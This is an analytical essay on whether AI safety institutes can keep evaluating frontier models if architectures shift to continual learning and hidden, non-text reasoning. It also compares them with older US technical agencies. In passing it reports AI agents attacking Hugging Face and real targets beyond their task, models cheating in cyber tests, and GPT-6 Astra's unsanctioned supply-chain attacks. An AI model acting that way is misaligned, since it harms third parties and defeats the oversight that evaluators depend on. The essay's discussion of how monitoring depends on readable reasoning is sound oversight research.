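Imagine that a leading developer releases a system that keeps learning after its release, stores what it has learned as numbers instead of written notes, and reasons without writing anything down. This isn't an arbitrary choice. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, list memory that people can't read and continual updates to a model's parameters among the changes that could undermine today's methods. The testers would have to work through roughly these steps:

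1. Find out how the system works, which probably means persuading the developer to share details of its design.
2. Connect the system to the test software, or write new software if the system doesn't wait for requests and respond to them one at a time.
3. Decide which version to test, since it changes as it learns.
4. Learn how to bring out its full abilities. A low score is worthless if the testers simply didn't know how to use the system.
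5. Find another way to check its reasoning.
6. Run old and new systems on the same tasks, alongside human experts, to find out what the new scores mean.
7. Agree with the developer on access after release, as well as before it.

After the third step, pre-deployment test results could go out of date as each copy of a system learns. Suppose the testers give the system 40 hacking challenges in March and it solves ten. By September a bank's copy has learned mostly about accounts and still solves ten, while a security company's copy has learned from its customers' networks and solves 25. The March report was accurate, but it is now little help in judging the security company's copy. The institutes would have to test repeatedly, or study how fast the system can learn.

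The fifth step may be the hardest. Today's leading models usually write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Testers can read it to see whether a model has noticed it is being tested, or why it did something nobody asked for. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being told to. According to Peter Wildeford, a policy director at a Washington think tank, the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways to piece together what happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

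Without that text, testers would have to rely more on a system's behavior and on measurements of its internal activity. Taylor and colleagues think that watching actions works as a minimum where harmful actions are obvious, but isn't enough by itself. They consider methods that look inside a model promising but not mature enough to replace the text.

Nobody knows how long all this would take. The best available clue is how the UK institute dealt with three years of smaller changes.

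### How testing changed from 2023 to 2026

When the UK institute opened, the leading models mostly answered questions. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 began a shift to models that reason at length before answering, and by 2026 developers were selling agents that could work for hours. The institute changed its methods over this period, as its posts show.

| Published | What the UK institute reported |
|---|---|
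| May 2024 | First technical results, from cyber, chemical, biological and agent tests |
| September 2024 | Lessons from months of asking models hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically |
| December 2024 | Joint test of o1 with the US center |
| August 2025 | A toolkit for running agents in sandboxes |
| October 2025 | Methods for studying the full record of an agent's work |
| February or March 2026 | Results from two cyber ranges, and evidence that small computing budgets hide what models can do |
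| July 2026 | Cheating by models in all of its tests of cyber abilities |

The institute never had to start its testing over. It had tried agent tasks by May 2024, before agents were very useful to most people, and it kept using the older tests alongside the new ones. It could also test o1 with methods it had developed for earlier models.

Understanding what the results meant took longer. Models like o1 do better when they have more computing power to think with, but testers normally cap how much a model may use. About 14 months after the o1 report, the institute and Irregular, a security company, published evidence that testers need to allow recent models a lot of computing power to see what they can do in cyber tasks. In the summer of 2026 the institute added that raising the cap changes how capable a model looks, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing.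 Some of the institute's earlier scores were therefore probably too low.

The sandbox toolkit came about 15 months after the first published agent results, and the cyber ranges came nearly two years after them. The institute used some of these tools internally before it published them, so the real delays were shorter. Even so, a year or more is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

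The institute can move faster in an emergency. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But its staff knew what had gone wrong, and many of the fixes were ordinary computer security measures. With a new architecture, they might spend the first few months identifying the problem.

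All these changes also happened within one family of designs. GPT-4o, o1 and the agents of 2026 take in text, produce text and learn mainly before release, so a program the institute first shared in the spring of 2024 could still run its tests two years later. The institutes have shown they can keep up as models with the same basic design do harder things, but they haven't yet had to test a leading system that lacked the features their tools rely on.

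### The reported change in GPT-6 Astra

The closest thing to such a test came in September 2026, when the press reported, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that part of the model was a "looped transformer". A looped transformer sends its numbers through some of its layers several times instead of once, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. That extra reasoning leaves no text for a monitor to read.

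Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had spoken up for the US center, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

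Later research from his company found a larger role for architecture than that reply suggested. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. But better basic training does too, and the team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. An institute that watched only for new architectures would therefore miss part of the problem.

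OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed the looped design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that the company reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its chain of thought. The paper adds that no leading model is confirmed to reason entirely in a hidden form, so Astra is at most a step in that direction.

The UK institute's methods still worked on Astra. Before the model's public release, the institute's testers put it through simulated cyber tests to see whether it would attack targets outside its task. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers could count these attacks by watching what the model did, which is good evidence that tests based on actions can still work after a modest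 change of design. Losing readable reasoning would be a bigger problem for working out why a model attacked.

### Older bodies that met a new technology

Governments have kept technical bodies running through bigger changes than a new AI architecture. Two American examples are well documented, and one of them is NIST, the US center's parent agency.

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915. The committee built wind tunnels and became very good at improving propeller planes, but it was much slower to take up the jet engine. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, calculated for the committee that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles an hour. He was right about the speeds of the day, but planes got faster. Germany flew a jet in 1939 and Britain in 1941, and the first American jet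 used an engine based on a British design.

The committee recovered after the war with research on flight near and beyond the speed of sound. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and a year later NASA opened with the committee's laboratories and about 8,000 staff at its core. A count of abolished agencies might well include the committee, but its people and equipment moved to a larger mission with far more money.

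Each new technology brought the National Bureau of Standards more work, because it needed measuring. The bureau began in 1901 with weights, measures and electrical units. It later took on radio, built an atomic clock in 1949 and had one of the first modern computers running in 1950. Congress renamed it the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988 and gave it more responsibility for helping industry.

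The bureau's best-known crisis was political. In 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out its director, Allen Astin, after the bureau's tests found that a powder sold to revive car batteries did not work. Scientists protested, and Weeks had to reinstate him. The National Academy of Sciences later supported the tests. That same year the government moved the bureau's weapons laboratories and about 2,000 people to the armed forces, more than the bureau had ever lost so quickly to a change in technology.

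Bodies that closed because their technology became obsolete are harder to find. One fairly clear case is the US Army's Coast Artillery Corps, which operated the big guns that protected American harbors. By the Second World War, aircraft and landings on undefended beaches had made fixed guns much less useful. The Army still began a large program to build new harbor batteries in 1940, but it abandoned much of the program during the war and abolished the corps in 1950. Even then, another branch continued the corps' anti-aircraft work.

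These cases suggest that an agency is more likely to survive a change in technology if its job is broader than any one machine. The aeronautics committee was responsible for flight and the bureau for measurement, while the corps was closely identified with its guns. The AI institutes look more like the committee and the bureau. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) groups the UK institute's tests under subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and autonomous behavior, all of which would still matter if another architecture replaced transformers.

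But the comparison is too favorable to the institutes in other ways. Both older bodies had founding statutes, their own laboratories and decades to build a reputation. The committee could spend several years catching up on jets partly because Congress kept it open. An office of 30 people without a statute might not get that long. The two American successes are also famous because they survived, so they are weak evidence of how often such bodies fail.

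### How politics and technology would interact

Every step in rebuilding the tests needs money, skilled people or a developer's help, and governments have a lot of control over all three. If the work would take one person 120 months, twelve engineers could in principle finish it in ten, but a team cut to four would need thirty. If developers changed their designs every two years, the small team would never catch up. Real work doesn't divide so neatly, but a budget that just covers running existing tests may be far too small for replacing them.

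A political reversal would do more damage during a change in AI architecture than before one. An institute that lost half its engineers while the architecture was stable could keep running its old tests for a while, but during a change it would be losing the people who could design the new tests it needed. It might also lose clearances and personal trust, which a new architecture alone would not affect.

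Access would also become more political. To test a new architecture properly, an institute may need to know how it works as well as be able to use it. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to be able to check the relevant details of a model's design, instead of relying on the developer's claim that the model still needs its written reasoning. Companies have good reasons to refuse, because rivals could use these details to train their own models. The institutes could not force companies to share them, and a government that wanted to protect its leading companies might not ask them to.

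Laws can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for training calculations has the same weakness as the parameter count in executive order 14110. If a new design reached the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, its developer could stay below that threshold. Congress must pass a new law to change a number in a statute, unless the existing law lets officials adjust it.

A new architecture could also give politicians a reason to close or expand an institute. A minister who already wanted to close one could say that it had spent its money on tests for outdated systems, which would be easier to argue in public than that its findings were embarrassing. But a frightening new system could lead politicians to expand an institute, as Sputnik led them to expand the aeronautics committee into NASA. Concern about AI's abilities helped bring the UK institute its extra £120 million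 in October 2026.

More concern doesn't guarantee a bigger role for the existing institute, though. After Anthropic's Mythos showed how good a model could be at hacking, the White House gave the lead on cyber tests to the National Security Agency and others. If the next surprise came from a system that kept learning after deployment, officials might again choose a more powerful agency instead of one that had already studied the problem.

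### The case that architecture is the greater danger

A change in AI architecture could leave an institute producing careful reports about the wrong thing, even if it had secure funding, plenty of experts and complete freedom to publish. There might be no evidence that this had happened, whereas political changes usually leave some. Newspapers reported Collin Burns's dismissal within days, and people noticed when the US center's announcement of new agreements disappeared.

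If developers gradually move to systems that learn after release, a well-funded institute could test a fresh copy of every new model before release, find nothing alarming, and publish its results on schedule. It would score well on all seven parts of durability, even if dangerous abilities appeared months later in copies it never tested. Its reassuring reports might lead ministers to take fewer precautions than they would have taken without an institute.

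*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which the UK's AISI published in May 2026, gives this argument some support. It acknowledged that current oversight methods rely on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in text. It warned that hidden reasoning would severely weaken monitoring, and that some loss of oversight "could go unnoticed" because nobody routinely tracks many of the features that matter. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether designs with hidden reasoning will become dominant.

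The institute may also be overlooking some possible changes. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025, AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to be enough for AI that can do most intellectual work. It was open about this choice and made it for a sensible reason, to study what might happen soon. Some of those experts still thought models would have to learn continually. But people who expected a completely different design had less input, and they are the most likely to notice what the institute is missing.

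The best reply is that the UK institute has noticed the problem and is measuring it. Since May, its tests of unreleased models have tracked the features that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reports that many of these features are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) had already conceded that AI's progress had overtaken several of the practices used to oversee it, and that risks were now emerging during development.

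The British institute could still miss a design that a developer kept secret, or one that weakened a feature it hadn't thought to measure. The aeronautics committee considered jets and dismissed them for good reasons, but didn't reconsider them soon enough. The US center may be tracking the same changes as its British counterpart, but it has published so little since June 2026 that outsiders can't tell.
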